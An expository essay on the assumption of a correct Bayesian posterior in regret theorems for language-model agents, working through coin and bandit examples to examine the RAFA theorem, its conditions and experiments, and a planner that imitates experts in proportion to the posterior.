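# Guarantees for language-model agents that assume a correct Bayesian posterior

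## Posteriors, in-context learning and regret

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, repeatedly picks an action and reads the result. The network's weights usually stay fixed during this process, so the agent learns about its task only from the growing record in its prompt, or context. Researchers have proved theorems about such agents, for instance that their losses per step shrink with experience, or that their chance of doing harm stays under a limit. Some of these proofs assume that the model predicts as well as an ideal statistician who started with the right beliefs and used Bayes' rule to update them on the same record.

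### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% of the time or 20% of the time, and nobody knows which. The prior, or belief before the evidence, is even: 1/2 for each hypothesis. The coin then lands heads twice. The likelihood, which is how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, comes to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for the first hypothesis and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products so that they sum to one:

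P(0.8 coin | two heads) = (0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.04) = 16/17 ≈ 0.941

This is the posterior, the belief after the evidence. An agent mostly needs to forecast what happens next, and for that it needs the posterior predictive, which is the average of the probabilities that the hypotheses give the next observation, weighted by each hypothesis's posterior probability. Here it is 16/17 × 0.8 + 1/17 × 0.2 = 13/17, or about 0.765. Predicting with this weighted average is called Bayesian model averaging. Using only the likelier hypothesis would give 0.8, which ignores the 1 in 17 chance that this hypothesis is wrong.

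A reasoner who uses the square root of each likelihood gives each flip half its due weight. After two heads, the adjusted likelihoods are 0.8 and 0.2, so the posterior for the 0.8 coin is 0.8 instead of 0.941, and the next head gets probability 0.68 instead of 0.765.

Two standard measures of that error are total variation distance and KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is about 0.085 for the next flip and about 0.141 for the beliefs about the coin. The forecasts are closer than the beliefs because the hypotheses differ by only 0.6 in the probability they give the next flip. KL divergence is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability under one distribution and q the probability under the other. With natural logarithms, it is 0.0174 from the correct forecast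 to the mistaken one and 0.0186 in the other direction, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is infinite if q gives zero probability to an outcome that p allows, however rare. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to at most the square root of half the KL divergence, which is 0.093 here.

The half-weight reasoner's forecast eventually approaches the correct one. Each head should multiply the odds for the 0.8 coin by four, and this reasoner multiplies them by two, so after ten heads in a row the two forecasts differ by less than 0.001. Other errors are permanent. A reasoner who starts out certain that the coin favours tails will stay certain, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for the 0.8 coin, and a prior of zero stays zero.

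### Calibration, coherence and fidelity

A forecaster can be judged on calibration, coherence and posterior fidelity. Calibration means that events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Coherence means that the forecaster's probabilities obey the probability axioms and are consistent with one another. Posterior fidelity is how close the forecaster's stated or implied posterior is to the correct one. Evidence that a forecaster has one of these properties is weak evidence that it has the others, as a long series of coins, half of each kind, shows.

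One forecaster always states the base rate. It gives the next flip a 0.5 chance of landing heads, whatever the coin has done so far. It gives the first two flips a 0.34 chance of both landing heads, because that happens with 64% of the coins in one half of the series and 4% of those in the other. Both answers are perfectly calibrated, but they are not coherent, since 0.5 for the first flip and 0.5 for the second after a head imply 0.25 for the pair. Fidelity is also poor, because after two heads the forecaster still says 0.5 when the correct answer is 0.765.

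Another forecaster is sure that every coin lands heads 90% of the time, and so gives probability 0.9 to one head, 0.81 to two in a row and 0.729 to three. These probabilities are consistent with each other, but they are wrong because half the flips land tails.

Exact fidelity ensures coherence, and also calibration if the coins really come from the prior, but near fidelity does not fully ensure either. For example, someone might give 0.77 to heads and 0.24 to tails after seeing two heads. Both numbers are within 0.006 of the correct values, but they add up to 1.01, and heads follow in 76.5% of such cases, not 77%.

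A posterior is correct only relative to a prior. Suppose the mint makes nine heads-favouring coins for every tails-favouring one. For a person with an even prior, the correct posterior predictive probability of a third head after two heads is still 13/17, or about 76.5%, but in that world a third head follows two heads about 79.6% of the time. Anyone who assumes a correct posterior in a proof therefore has to specify whose prior it comes from.

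### Why a text predictor might follow Bayes' rule

In-context learning occurs when a model improves at a task by using examples in its prompt, with its weights unchanged. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* traces serious study of it to the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In that paper, Brown and colleagues found that larger models made better use of the examples, though the examples brought no clear gain on one test, Winograd.

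Nobody programmed Bayes' rule into these networks, but there is a simple reason to expect training to produce something like it. Suppose we train a network to predict flips from many short sequences, each from a coin that is equally likely to be of either kind. On average, 34 in 100 sequences begin with two heads, and 26 of those 34 continue with a third. After two heads, the network therefore minimizes its error by giving heads a probability of 26/34, which is 13/17 again. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, derive a general version for regression tasks. Under squared error, the best possible in-context predictor is the posterior mean, and a trained model's average error is exactly the sum of the posterior variance, which no model can remove, and a "Bayes gap" between the model and the ideal predictor. They prove that this gap shrinks as the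 number and length of training prompts grow for one simplified kind of transformer, the network design behind most language models.

All of this holds on average over the contexts seen in training. Training doesn't penalize a network for bad answers to contexts it never sees, so Wakayama and Suzuki's bound on the gap grows as the test inputs move away from the training inputs. This is why coverage is needed, meaning that the training data must include the kinds of context the agent will meet.

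*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) addresses two difficulties: words in a text depend on one another, and a prompt full of worked examples looks unlike most of a model's training data. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits the paper with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning. The paper assumes that each training document is generated from a hidden "concept" drawn from a prior. The concept determines how a hidden Markov model behaves as it moves at random between unseen states and emits a word from each. For Wikipedia biographies, for example, the concept would capture the usual order of name, nationality and occupation. To continue a document well, a language model has to infer the concept from the earlier sentences.

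In a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", the examples are independent but share one concept. The jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" would be very improbable in a real biography, so the standard theorems about posteriors converging on the truth do not apply. Xie and colleagues instead compare the evidence that each example provides against a rival concept, measured as a KL divergence summed over the example's words, with an allowance for these improbable transitions. If the evidence exceeds the allowance for every rival, each rival's weight relative to the true concept falls exponentially with the number of examples, and in the limit of infinitely many examples the model's most likely answer is the best one. When some rivals are too close to the true concept to tell apart, Xie and colleagues bound the extra error by a term that shrinks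 roughly in inverse proportion to the length of each example.

The theorem proves less than is often assumed. Xie and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the network computes the posterior predictive, because they assume that it fits the training distribution exactly. They also assume that the prompt's concept is among those in training. Their conclusion covers only the top answer in the limit. The half-weight reasoner from the coin example would give the correct top answer immediately, since 0.68 and 0.765 both make heads the more likely outcome.

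Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic data of this kind, with five concepts and about 10 million tokens. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length. In-context learning failed when the training data held only one concept, when the transitions were random, and when the prompt came from a concept outside the training set. Reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. This order effect is compatible with the Bayesian account, because the examples in a prompt are not independent under the training distribution, and the exact posterior may also depend on their order.

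Another result from the same experiments bears more directly on the assumption of a correct posterior: networks that fit the training distribution about equally well on average can evidently differ a lot in what they do with a prompt. In one setting, transformers with 12 and 16 layers both had a loss of 1.33 on held-out training-style text, but their in-context accuracies were 81% and 85%. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%.

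Later theorists built on the paper by Xie and colleagues because, if a Bayesian formula can describe a language model's predictions, decades of theorems about Bayesian learners apply to the model. *Reason for Future, Act for Now* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites the paper in support of posterior alignment, the assumption that the model's prediction equals the correct posterior predictive for every possible context. This assumption is much stronger than anything Xie and colleagues prove.

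Evidence on real models is mixed. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with output from 40 hidden Markov models and tested whether the correct posterior over the hidden states could be read from the networks' internal activity. A linear readout recovered it well, with a peak R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.83 and 0.99. They then took the part of the activity that the readout had identified and overwrote it with values matching the correct posterior. The predictions stayed about as good as before, while control interventions made them substantially worse. So the models represent something close to the correct posterior and use it to make predictions. However, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the hypothesis that in-context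 learning is Bayesian on data whose order carries no information, and rejected it.

### What a regret bound guarantees

An agent's choices also determine what evidence it gets, and theorists usually study this in bandit problems, named after slot machines. The agent faces several machines with unknown payout rates and pulls one in each of T rounds. Its regret in a given environment is the expected total from the best machine minus its own expected total. Bayesian regret is the value lost against the best policy, averaged over environments drawn from the prior:

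Bayesian regret(T) = E[ sum over t = 1, …, T of (value of the best policy − value of the agent's policy in round t) ]

The expectation E is over both the draw of the environment and the randomness in individual rounds. Liu and colleagues use the same definition for tasks with many states, where the value of a policy is the expected future reward from the current state, with later rewards weighted less.

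The usual aim, as in *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (2026), is sublinear regret, meaning that the average regret per round falls to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) give the classic example in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*. With A slot machines, rewards between 0 and 1 and a known prior, Thompson sampling (drawing one hypothesis from the posterior and taking the action that is best under it) has Bayesian regret of at most √(A T log A). For two machines, this bound is about 118 after 10,000 rounds and 1,177 after a million, so the bound on average regret per round falls from 0.012 to 0.0012.

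Under linear regret the average loss per step stays above a constant. Someone who picks at random between machines that pay out 80% and 20% of the time loses 0.3 per round on average, in the millionth round as in the first. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than T in total, however foolish it is. A bound that grows linearly is therefore compatible with an agent that never learns, and theorists do not count it as a guarantee. (In practice the slope matters. A loss of 0.001 per round stays below the two-machine bound above for about 1.4 million rounds.)

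Foster and Rakhlin's proof bounds the regret of each round in terms of how much that round's result is expected to reveal about which machine is best, measured as the KL divergence between the posterior after the round and the posterior before it. The results can reveal at most log A in total, so rounds with high regret have to become rare. This argument works because the agent's posterior is the true one, and Foster and Rakhlin stress that it depends on access to the true prior. For simple bandits, other proofs work with a deliberately vague prior.

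A Bayesian bound only limits regret averaged over the prior. Regret against the best machine is never negative, so an environment with prior weight w can have regret of at most the Bayesian regret divided by w. At a weight of one half, the 118 above becomes 236, which is still useful. At one in a million, it becomes 118 million, which is useless because the most an agent can lose over 10,000 rounds is 10,000. The bound gives no guarantee for an environment with weight zero, which includes any environment the prior leaves out and, if the prior spreads over a continuum, every single environment. An agent in use faces one fixed environment, so the bound is useful there only if the prior gave that environment substantial weight. Worst-case bounds avoid this problem because they hold for every environment in a class. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes*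 (2022) points out that a worst-case bound is also a Bayesian bound, but the reverse does not hold.

Averaging can also hide bad runs. *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) covers a setting where losses may change over time, so an agent can sometimes beat the best fixed action and have negative regret. For some priors in that setting, Thompson sampling with a correct posterior has linear regret in a constant fraction of runs, but equally large negative regret in other runs cancels it out in the average.

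## A regret theorem that assumes posterior alignment

Liu and colleagues presented an agent called RAFA ("reason for future, act for now") at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. They call it the first autonomous language-model agent with a provable regret guarantee. Its regret bound grows in proportion to √T, like the classic bound for Thompson sampling, and the proof assumes posterior alignment.

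### Planning many steps, taking one

RAFA keeps a memory buffer, a growing list of records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. At every step, the program prompts the language model with the buffer in three roles. As "Elite", the model proposes a few candidate actions. As "Model", it predicts the state each action would lead to. As "Critic", it estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from that state. The program combines these calls into a tree of predicted futures and picks the path the Critic rates highest. The agent takes only the first action on that path, discards the rest of the plan, adds the result to the buffer and plans again from the new state.

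One of the test tasks is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 2, 5, 8 and 11, a solution is (11 − 5) × 8/2. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the agent tries to use the 2 twice, the environment rejects the move, and the agent notes the mistake and replans without repeating it.

The agent plans from an older copy of the buffer until a "switching condition" holds, and then adds to the prompt all records made since the last switch.

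### What posterior alignment requires

Let θ be a complete description of an environment: the reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the states that can follow. The true environment θ* is a random draw from a prior. Write D for the record in the prompt, s for the current state, a for an action, r for its reward and s′ for the next state. Assumption 5.3 of Liu and colleagues is

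P_LLM(s′, r | D, s, a) = P_post(s′, r | D, s, a)

for every possible D, s, a, r and s′. The left side is the language model's forecast. The right side is the posterior predictive, with weights P(θ | D) on the possible environments.

The theorem bounds regret averaged over environments drawn from some prior, and it requires the model to start from the same prior. But nobody chooses the prior of a network trained on internet text. In the mint example above, the forecaster updated flawlessly, but its probability for the third flip was still off by three percentage points because it started from an even prior.

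The model also needs the right likelihood, which is hard to get when the record contains the agent's own actions. Suppose there are two slot machines, one good and one bad, and in the training text, people who know the machines choose the good one 90% of the time. Given the text "the player chose machine A", the model should then assign A a 90% chance of being the good one. But if the player is an agent that knows nothing about the machines and chooses at random, the choice carries no information, and the probability should be 50%. The posterior in Assumption 5.3 counts only the outcomes of actions as evidence, so a model that has learned from its training text to treat choices as evidence too will violate the assumption even before the first payout is observed.

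Finally, the update must be correct for every context. The posterior doesn't depend on the order of the records in D, so shuffling them must leave the forecast unchanged. Order effects like those Xie and colleagues measured would break alignment. The model must update as accurately on a record of 500 steps as on a record of five, including in odd situations that only the agent's own earlier mistakes could have produced. Taken literally, the assumption even covers records that no environment could generate, for which no posterior exists.

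Liu and colleagues stress that to act well, an aligned model would still have to look ahead, because the action with the best immediate reward may lead to bad outcomes later. It would also need data to reduce its uncertainty.

### From correct forecasts to a √T bound

Let V(s) be an estimate of the total future reward from state s, with a reward n steps away multiplied by γⁿ for some discount factor γ below 1. In environment θ, the value of an action, looking one step ahead, is

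(B_θ V)(s, a) = r_θ(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′) under θ)

This quantity is called a backup. Proposition 5.4 concerns the backup that the language model computes from its own forecasts. Under posterior alignment,

r_LLM(D)(s, a) + γ × (average of V(s′) under the model) = E over θ from P(θ | D) of (B_θ V)(s, a)

In other words, the model performs Bayesian model averaging. The proof takes a few lines because a backup is an average over next states, and swapping the order of two averages doesn't change the result.

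Suppose an action succeeds if the coin with two possible biases lands heads. Success leads to a state worth 10, failure to a state worth 0, and γ is 0.9. The backup is then 7.2 if the coin favours heads and 1.8 if it favours tails. After two heads, the weights 16/17 and 1/17 give an average of about 6.88, and an aligned model would output exactly this average.

Theorem 5.7 bounds RAFA's Bayesian regret after T steps by

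O( (κ + 1) L √(E[H_0 − H_T]) √T / (1 − γ) + ε T / (1 − γ) + L E[H_0 − H_T] / (1 − γ) )

where O( ) hides constant factors. H_t is the entropy of the posterior after t steps, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about θ, so H_0 − H_T is how much the agent learns in total. L is the largest size that a reward plus a value can have, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter, which is 10 for γ = 0.9. The coefficient κ measures how far the agent's experience carries over to the states that the best policy would visit.

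The leading term grows like √T as long as the total learning grows slowly. Liu and colleagues show that in a linear setting with d features, the total learning grows only like d log T, and the whole bound becomes roughly √(d³T).

The ε term is the regret that imperfect planning adds. It grows linearly in T even with a perfect posterior, so ε has to shrink like 1/√T for the regret to be sublinear. For value iteration, a standard planning method, Liu and colleagues prove that a lookahead of 1 + log(ε/L)/log γ steps, with the fraction rounded up, is enough. With L = 1 and γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.01 takes 45 steps. In two of their experiments, the searches went two and four steps deep and relied on the Critic beyond that.

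The last term accounts for switches between plans. Each switch adds at most a constant to the bound, and there are at most 1 + (H_0 − H_T)/log 2 switches.

The conference version of Liu and colleagues' bound also includes a constant η, which comes from a condition explained below. The theorem in the longer version omits η, although its proof produces a factor of √η. The constants matter in practice. With κ = η = L = 1, γ = 0.9 and a total entropy reduction of 10 nats, the proof's leading term is about 179√T. If rewards are nonnegative, L = 1 means that no policy can lose more than one unit per step. The bound therefore falls below the worst possible loss only after about 32,000 steps, whereas the Game of 24 runs stopped after 20 attempts.

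### Where the proof uses alignment

The regret of a step is the value of the best policy minus the value of the agent's policy. Liu and colleagues add and subtract the planner's estimate of the value, which splits the regret into two terms. The missed opportunity is the best policy's value minus the estimate, and the overestimate is the estimate minus the value of the agent's policy. The overestimate depends on errors in the model's backups at the states the agent visits.

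Write m for the model's backup at such a state. Given the record, the true environment is a random draw from the posterior, because nature and the model share a prior. The expected squared error is therefore

E[(m − B_θ V)²] = Var(B_θ V) + (m − E[B_θ V])²

with θ drawn from the posterior. Under alignment, Proposition 5.4 makes m equal to E[B_θ V]. The last term is then zero, and the squared prediction error equals the posterior variance. (This is exact only right after a switch. Later states are themselves evidence about θ*, which the proof ignores.)

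In the coin example after two heads, the posterior variance of the backup is 1.61. The half-weight reasoner from the previous section forecasts heads with probability 0.68 and reports a backup of 6.12 instead of 6.88. Its expected squared error is 1.61 + 0.58 = 2.20.

The split matters because only the variance is sure to shrink. Liu and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to show that the variance is at most 2L² times the information that the next outcome is expected to give about θ. The total information cannot exceed the total fall in entropy, so the squared errors over all T steps sum to at most 8ηL² E[H_0 − H_T]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the errors sum to at most √T times the square root of this amount, which is the source of the √T in the theorem.

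Nothing comparable limits the squared bias. The half-weight reasoner's bias happens to fade with more flips, but a model whose forecast stayed 0.05 too low no matter how many flips it saw would keep a squared bias of 0.2 in this example even after the variance had vanished. Its total error would then grow in proportion to T.

### Two further conditions, and two variants

The agent plans from an old copy of its record, so the proof has to limit how out of date that copy can be. In the theorem's version of RAFA, the agent switches to the current record once the posterior entropy has fallen by more than log 2, or one bit, since the last switch. The regularity condition, Assumption 5.5, requires a constant η such that, until the switch, the information expected from any action under the old record is at most 4η times that expected under the current record. Liu and colleagues prove that this condition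 holds for linear environments with Gaussian uncertainty, where η = d/log(1 + d).

The condition fails in a simple case. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and the agent has even odds on which is which. The entropy starts at log 2 and cannot go below zero, so it can never fall by more than log 2. The switch therefore never happens, the prompt stays empty, and the agent loses 0.3 per round on average forever. This does not contradict the theorem, because no finite η exists here. As results come in, the information left to gain approaches zero, while the gain estimated from the old record stays large. Still, the proof does not cover a problem that basic algorithms solve. With continuous unknowns, the entropy can keep falling, so the agent can keep switching.

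Assumption 5.6, concentrability, deals with the missed opportunities. At each step, the squared backup error at the states the best policy would visit is divided by the squared backup error at the agent's current state. The assumption is that this ratio, averaged over the T steps, is at most κ² for some finite κ.

This assumes away much of the difficulty of exploration. Suppose machine A always pays 0.5, and machine B either always pays 0.8 or always pays 0.1, with equal probability. An agent with a perfect posterior expects 0.45 from B. The basic version of RAFA plans with posterior averages and places no value on gaining information, so the agent plays A forever and loses 0.3 per round if B is the better machine. It makes no prediction errors on A, so the ratio's denominator is zero and κ is infinite. Even in theory, a correct posterior doesn't guarantee low regret, because the agent may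 not collect the evidence it needs.

Liu and colleagues offer two variants whose bounds don't include κ. One adds a bonus to the reward of each action, equal to √2 × L times the square root of the information the action is expected to yield. Machine B would reveal one bit, so its bonus would be about 1.18L and the agent would try it immediately.

The other variant applies Thompson sampling to whole environments. Under Assumption 5.9, which replaces Assumption 5.3, a mechanism built on the language model uses a record D to randomly draw a set of rewards and transition probabilities. Given D, backups under this draw and backups under the true environment must be independent and identically distributed, for every state, action, record and value function. In expectation, the best achievable value is then the same in the sampled and true environments, so the missed-opportunity part of the regret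 disappears.

Posterior sampling requires drawing a hypothesis, which a good forecast does not provide. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have a 0.8 or a 0.2 chance of heads. An aligned model gives the first flip a 0.5 chance of heads, but a posterior sampler has to commit to 0.8 half the time and to 0.2 the other half. Asking the language model for a random outcome gives heads or tails, not a hypothesis about the coin. Liu and colleagues suggest the bootstrap, which prompts the model with random resamples of its own record. They cite results that this approaches the posterior as data accumulate. But resampling a record with one entry always returns that entry, so the method produces no variety at the start, when uncertainty is greatest. In the conference version, Liu and colleagues write that practical implementations of both variants remain unclear.

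### The evidence and the experiments

Liu and colleagues support posterior alignment with earlier theory and their own tests of GPT-4 on a bandit with 100 arms, Llama 2-7B on word tasks, and GPT-3 on predicting a function's values. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt.

Rising accuracy is much weaker evidence than the theorem requires, because the half-weight reasoner's accuracy rises too. After zero, two and four heads from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, its forecasts are 0.5, 0.68 and 0.765. These get steadily closer to the truth, but the correct forecasts are 0.5, 0.765 and 0.798. Checking that the distributions are equal is possible only on tasks whose correct posterior is known.

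RAFA performed well for its time. Liu and colleagues report that with GPT-4 it solved 93% of 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles. Tree of Thoughts, which searches but does not learn from feedback, solved 81%, and Reflexion, which learns from feedback but plans less, solved 21%. RAFA also completed 99.25% of 134 household tasks in the text simulator ALFWorld, compared with 92.54% for Reflexion. With GPT-3.5 it scored 46% on the puzzles, including runs that found all the steps to 24 without necessarily writing a correct formula.

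These results show that planning with feedback works. They do not show that the model's forecasts match a posterior, and some details suggest that they don't. The rules of arithmetic are certain, so under any sensible prior a correct posterior would never predict that the agent may use the 2 twice. The rules of BlocksWorld, a block-stacking puzzle, are also certain, yet the Vicuna models sometimes predicted the wrong arrangement after a move. RAFA's gains came partly from correcting errors that an aligned model would not make. In ALFWorld, the full record did not fit into the prompt, so the Model role received only the current episode, and the Critic received a summary that GPT-4 wrote after each failed episode.

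The experiments also depart from the theorem in the switching rule, since posterior entropy is hard to compute for a language model.

| Setting | When the agent updates its plan or context |
|---|---|
| Theorem 5.7 | Posterior entropy has fallen by more than log 2 since the last switch |
| Game of 24 | A reward is unexpected (in practice, zero) |
| ALFWorld | 20 steps in a row have failed |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | A forecast of the board, the opponent's move or the game's status was wrong |

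The practical rules respond to surprise, while the theorem's rule responds to growing certainty, so they can disagree about when to update. Someone who has seen two heads gives the heads-favouring coin a 94% chance. If the next flip is tails, that chance drops to 80% and the entropy rises from 0.22 to 0.50. A rule based on wrong forecasts would trigger an update here, but the theorem's rule would not. A long run of correct forecasts would trigger an update only under the theorem's rule.

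The surprise rules are sensible engineering, but the proof doesn't cover them. It relies on the entropy rule both to keep the old record from becoming outdated and to limit the number of switches. In a random environment, some forecasts keep failing however good the model is, so an agent that switches after each failure switches a number of times proportional to T. Each switch can add as much as 4L/(1 − γ) to the regret bound, so the bound becomes linear in T.

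### When alignment is only approximate

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues replace exact alignment with assumptions about training. They suppose that the training data consist of N independent examples. To make one, somebody draws an environment from the prior, lets a fixed policy act in it, stops at a random point, and stores the history so far together with what happened next. Corollary C.7 then needs three conditions:

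- Realizability: some setting of the network computes the correct posterior predictive exactly.
- Maximum likelihood: training finds the setting that gives the data the highest probability.
- Coverage: no combination of history, state and action is more than a fixed number of times likelier in use than in training. This has to hold for the agent's own actions and for those of the best policy.

Regularity and concentrability remain as before.

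The extra regret is easy to derive. Let d be the average total variation distance between the model's forecast and the correct one, over the situations that matter. A reward plus a value is at most L in size, so a forecast that is off by d shifts the backup by at most 2Ld. This error enters the proof once at the states the agent visits and once at the states the best policy would visit, and each time the proof divides by 1 − γ. Over T steps,

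extra regret ≤ (2LdT + 2LdT) / (1 − γ) = 4LdT / (1 − γ)

With L = 1 and γ = 0.9, the extra term is 40dT. An average error of one percentage point, d = 0.01, gives 0.4T. At d = 0.025 the term reaches T, the most any policy can lose when rewards are nonnegative, so the bound is vacuous. For nonnegative values, a sharper inequality halves the term, so the bound becomes vacuous at d = 0.05 instead. By comparison, the half-weight reasoner's forecast after two heads is off by 0.085. Liu and colleagues drop the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the last line of their derivation and in the corollary, so their published extra term is too small by a factor of 10 in this example.

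How small d can be depends on the training data. Liu and colleagues take a lemma on maximum likelihood from *FLAMBE* (2020), by Agarwal and colleagues, which bounds the average squared total variation distance by a multiple of log(|F|/δ)/N. Here |F| is the number of different models that training could produce and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The lemma as Liu and colleagues state it leaves out the square, but their next line has the correct consequence, which is that the average distance itself falls only with the square root:

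d ≤ C × √(8 log(|F|/δ) / N)

where C is the coverage ratio. Halving the error takes four times as much data.

Liu and colleagues remark that the extra regret vanishes as N goes to infinity, which is true for a fixed T. But a deployed model has a fixed training set, so the extra term grows linearly in T and the regret bound is no longer sublinear. To keep the total at √T, N has to grow in proportion to T.

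The corollary also gives no useful guarantee for a model of realistic size. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power of 112 billion settings. By this formula, reaching d = 0.025 takes about 10¹⁵ independent histories, even with perfect coverage. Neural networks generalize far better in practice than counting arguments like this imply, so the figure isn't a forecast of how much data training needs.

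Coverage is a worse problem. If the training policy picks between two actions at random, any particular sequence of 20 choices has a probability of about one in a million. An agent that follows a definite plan may make those choices whenever it gets the same results. The coverage ratio is then about a million after 20 steps, and it doubles with each further step. Training data from agents that behave like the final one would help a lot. A model that generalizes well beyond its data would also help, but the corollary does not assume this.

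A slightly wrong posterior can cause linear regret in Thompson sampling, but a linear upper bound alone does not prove that the regret is linear. The derivation also suggests a weaker requirement than alignment, because the bound depends on the sum of the forecast errors along the agent's path. If the error in step t shrank like 1/√t, the sum would be about 2√T and the whole bound would still grow like √T. The model could therefore be wrong early on without changing the bound's growth rate, provided its errors shrank quickly enough with experience. Neither the corollary nor the experiments show that any real model's errors shrink this quickly.

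Linear penalties of this kind are common. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) has a regret theorem for agents that learn from verbal feedback, in which an approximation error of δ per step adds a term proportional to δT. Errors by the verifier, the component that checks hypotheses against the feedback, add more regret: an error of size Δ adds a term proportional to √Δ T. Reducing the verifier's error by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the penalty only by a factor of 10.

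### Reusing the proof for a knowledge base

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Principled Framework for Knowledge-enhanced Large Language Model*, apply the same argument to question answering. The unknown environment θ is the content of a knowledge base, such as a graph of facts. The agent queries the knowledge base, adds the results to its memory buffer and plans the next query with a RAFA-style tree search. A judge scores whether the information is enough, and the loop ends when the score passes a threshold or the agent runs out of steps.

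Wang and colleagues conclude that regret is O(√T), reusing the proof from RAFA's first version, which assumed that the language model samples from the posterior. They assume that the model's posterior over θ is correct, that its training data have the same distribution as the contents of the knowledge base, and that the judge never errs. They report no experiments.

Wang and colleagues recommend external knowledge bases because language models invent facts and are expensive to update. A knowledge base is most useful when it holds things the model would not expect, such as a recent correction. The model's prior is likely to be wrong in those cases, which conflicts with the assumption about training data. The √T rate also describes long runs, whereas this loop is meant to stop as soon as it has enough information to answer one question. Wang and colleagues note that their analysis ignores any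 difference between the knowledge base and the real world.

A later paper, *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), makes a weaker assumption. It treats language models in repeated games as Bayesian learners that predict their opponents' strategies. Its explicit condition on the model's beliefs is that they give nonzero probability to everything that can happen in the game. This is far easier to satisfy than equality with a particular posterior, but it rules out only the permanent errors caused by a prior of zero. However, the argument still treats the model's forecasts as a posterior predictive, and the evidence it cites for this includes the paper in which Falck, Wang and Holmes rejected that hypothesis.

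## A planner that infers the task from expert examples

RAFA's guarantee relies on the language model's forecasts of what will happen. Many agents instead ask the model what to do, and *From Words to Actions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a regret bound for that design. The bound also assumes a correct posterior, but the agent uses the posterior to decide which expert to imitate.

### The planner and its training data

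The agent has three parts. The Planner, a language model, receives a request in words and breaks it into subgoals. To move a teapot from the stove to a shelf, it might issue "grasp the teapot", then "lift the teapot", and so on. The Actor, a controller trained beforehand, tries to carry out each subgoal through physical movements. The Reporter turns sensor data into text that describes the result to the Planner. The agent goes through T episodes of H steps each, with the record of all earlier episodes in its prompt.

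The Planner can read the request, but it lacks information about how the physical world responds to movements and what the Actor can do. He and colleagues combine these unknowns in a hidden variable z with finitely many possible values, called worlds here. The request and the world together determine which subgoals are best, so the Planner has to infer which version of the task it faces.

The theorem depends on how the training data are generated. A world is drawn from a prior, and a "behaviour policy" that does not depend on z chooses the subgoals for a number of episodes. At each step, an expert who knows the world writes down the best subgoal for the current situation. The network learns to predict the expert's subgoal from a record of the behaviour policy's subgoals and their results.

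### Copying experts in proportion to the posterior

He and colleagues first consider a "perfect setting", in which the language model reproduces the exact conditional probabilities of this training distribution for every prompt up to the training length. This is their version of posterior alignment. It implies that the probability of the Planner issuing subgoal g is

P_LLM(g | prompt) = sum over z of P(z | prompt) × π_z(g | request, current episode)

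where π_z is the policy of the expert for world z. The proof takes three lines. Once z is known, the expert's choice depends only on the request and the current episode, so earlier episodes matter only through the posterior. He and colleagues call the result Bayesian aggregated imitation learning.

If the posterior gives 70% to worlds whose experts choose "lift" and 30% to worlds whose experts choose "push", the Planner outputs "lift" 70% of the time. That is the same as drawing a world from the posterior and taking its expert's action, so the Planner performs Thompson sampling, with a fresh draw before every subgoal. RAFA's sampling variant needs a separate mechanism for drawing hypotheses, but the Planner needs only ordinary next-word prediction, because the network predicts the expert's action directly.

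### Correct inference and linear regret

He and his colleagues then prove that following these subgoals can lose reward. In their example, a safe subgoal gives a reward of 0.5 in every world and no information about which world is the true one. A risky subgoal always gives a reward of 1 in one world. In each of the other N − 1 worlds, it gives 1 with probability below one half and 0 otherwise. All N worlds are equally likely at the start, and the true one is the world where the risky subgoal always gives 1.

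Only one expert in N recommends the risky subgoal, so the Planner tries it with probability 1/N per episode, and the posterior stays the same until it does. The chance that it never does is (1 − 1/N)^T, which gives

regret(T) ≥ 0.5 × T × (1 − 1/N)^T

With as many worlds as episodes, this bound is about 0.18T, which is linear in T. For a fixed number of worlds, it soon becomes negligible and is already 0.005 with two worlds and ten episodes. The Planner's expected regret in this example stays below N − 1 however long it runs. After k successes, it waits on average Σ p_i^k more episodes before its next risky attempt, where p_i is the chance of success in rival world i. Because each p_i is below 1/2, these average waits total less than 2(N − 1) episodes, and each episode of waiting adds 0.5 to the regret.

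Sampling keeps the Planner from choosing the safe subgoal forever. With only three worlds, a Planner that always issued the most probable subgoal would do that and lose 0.5 per episode.

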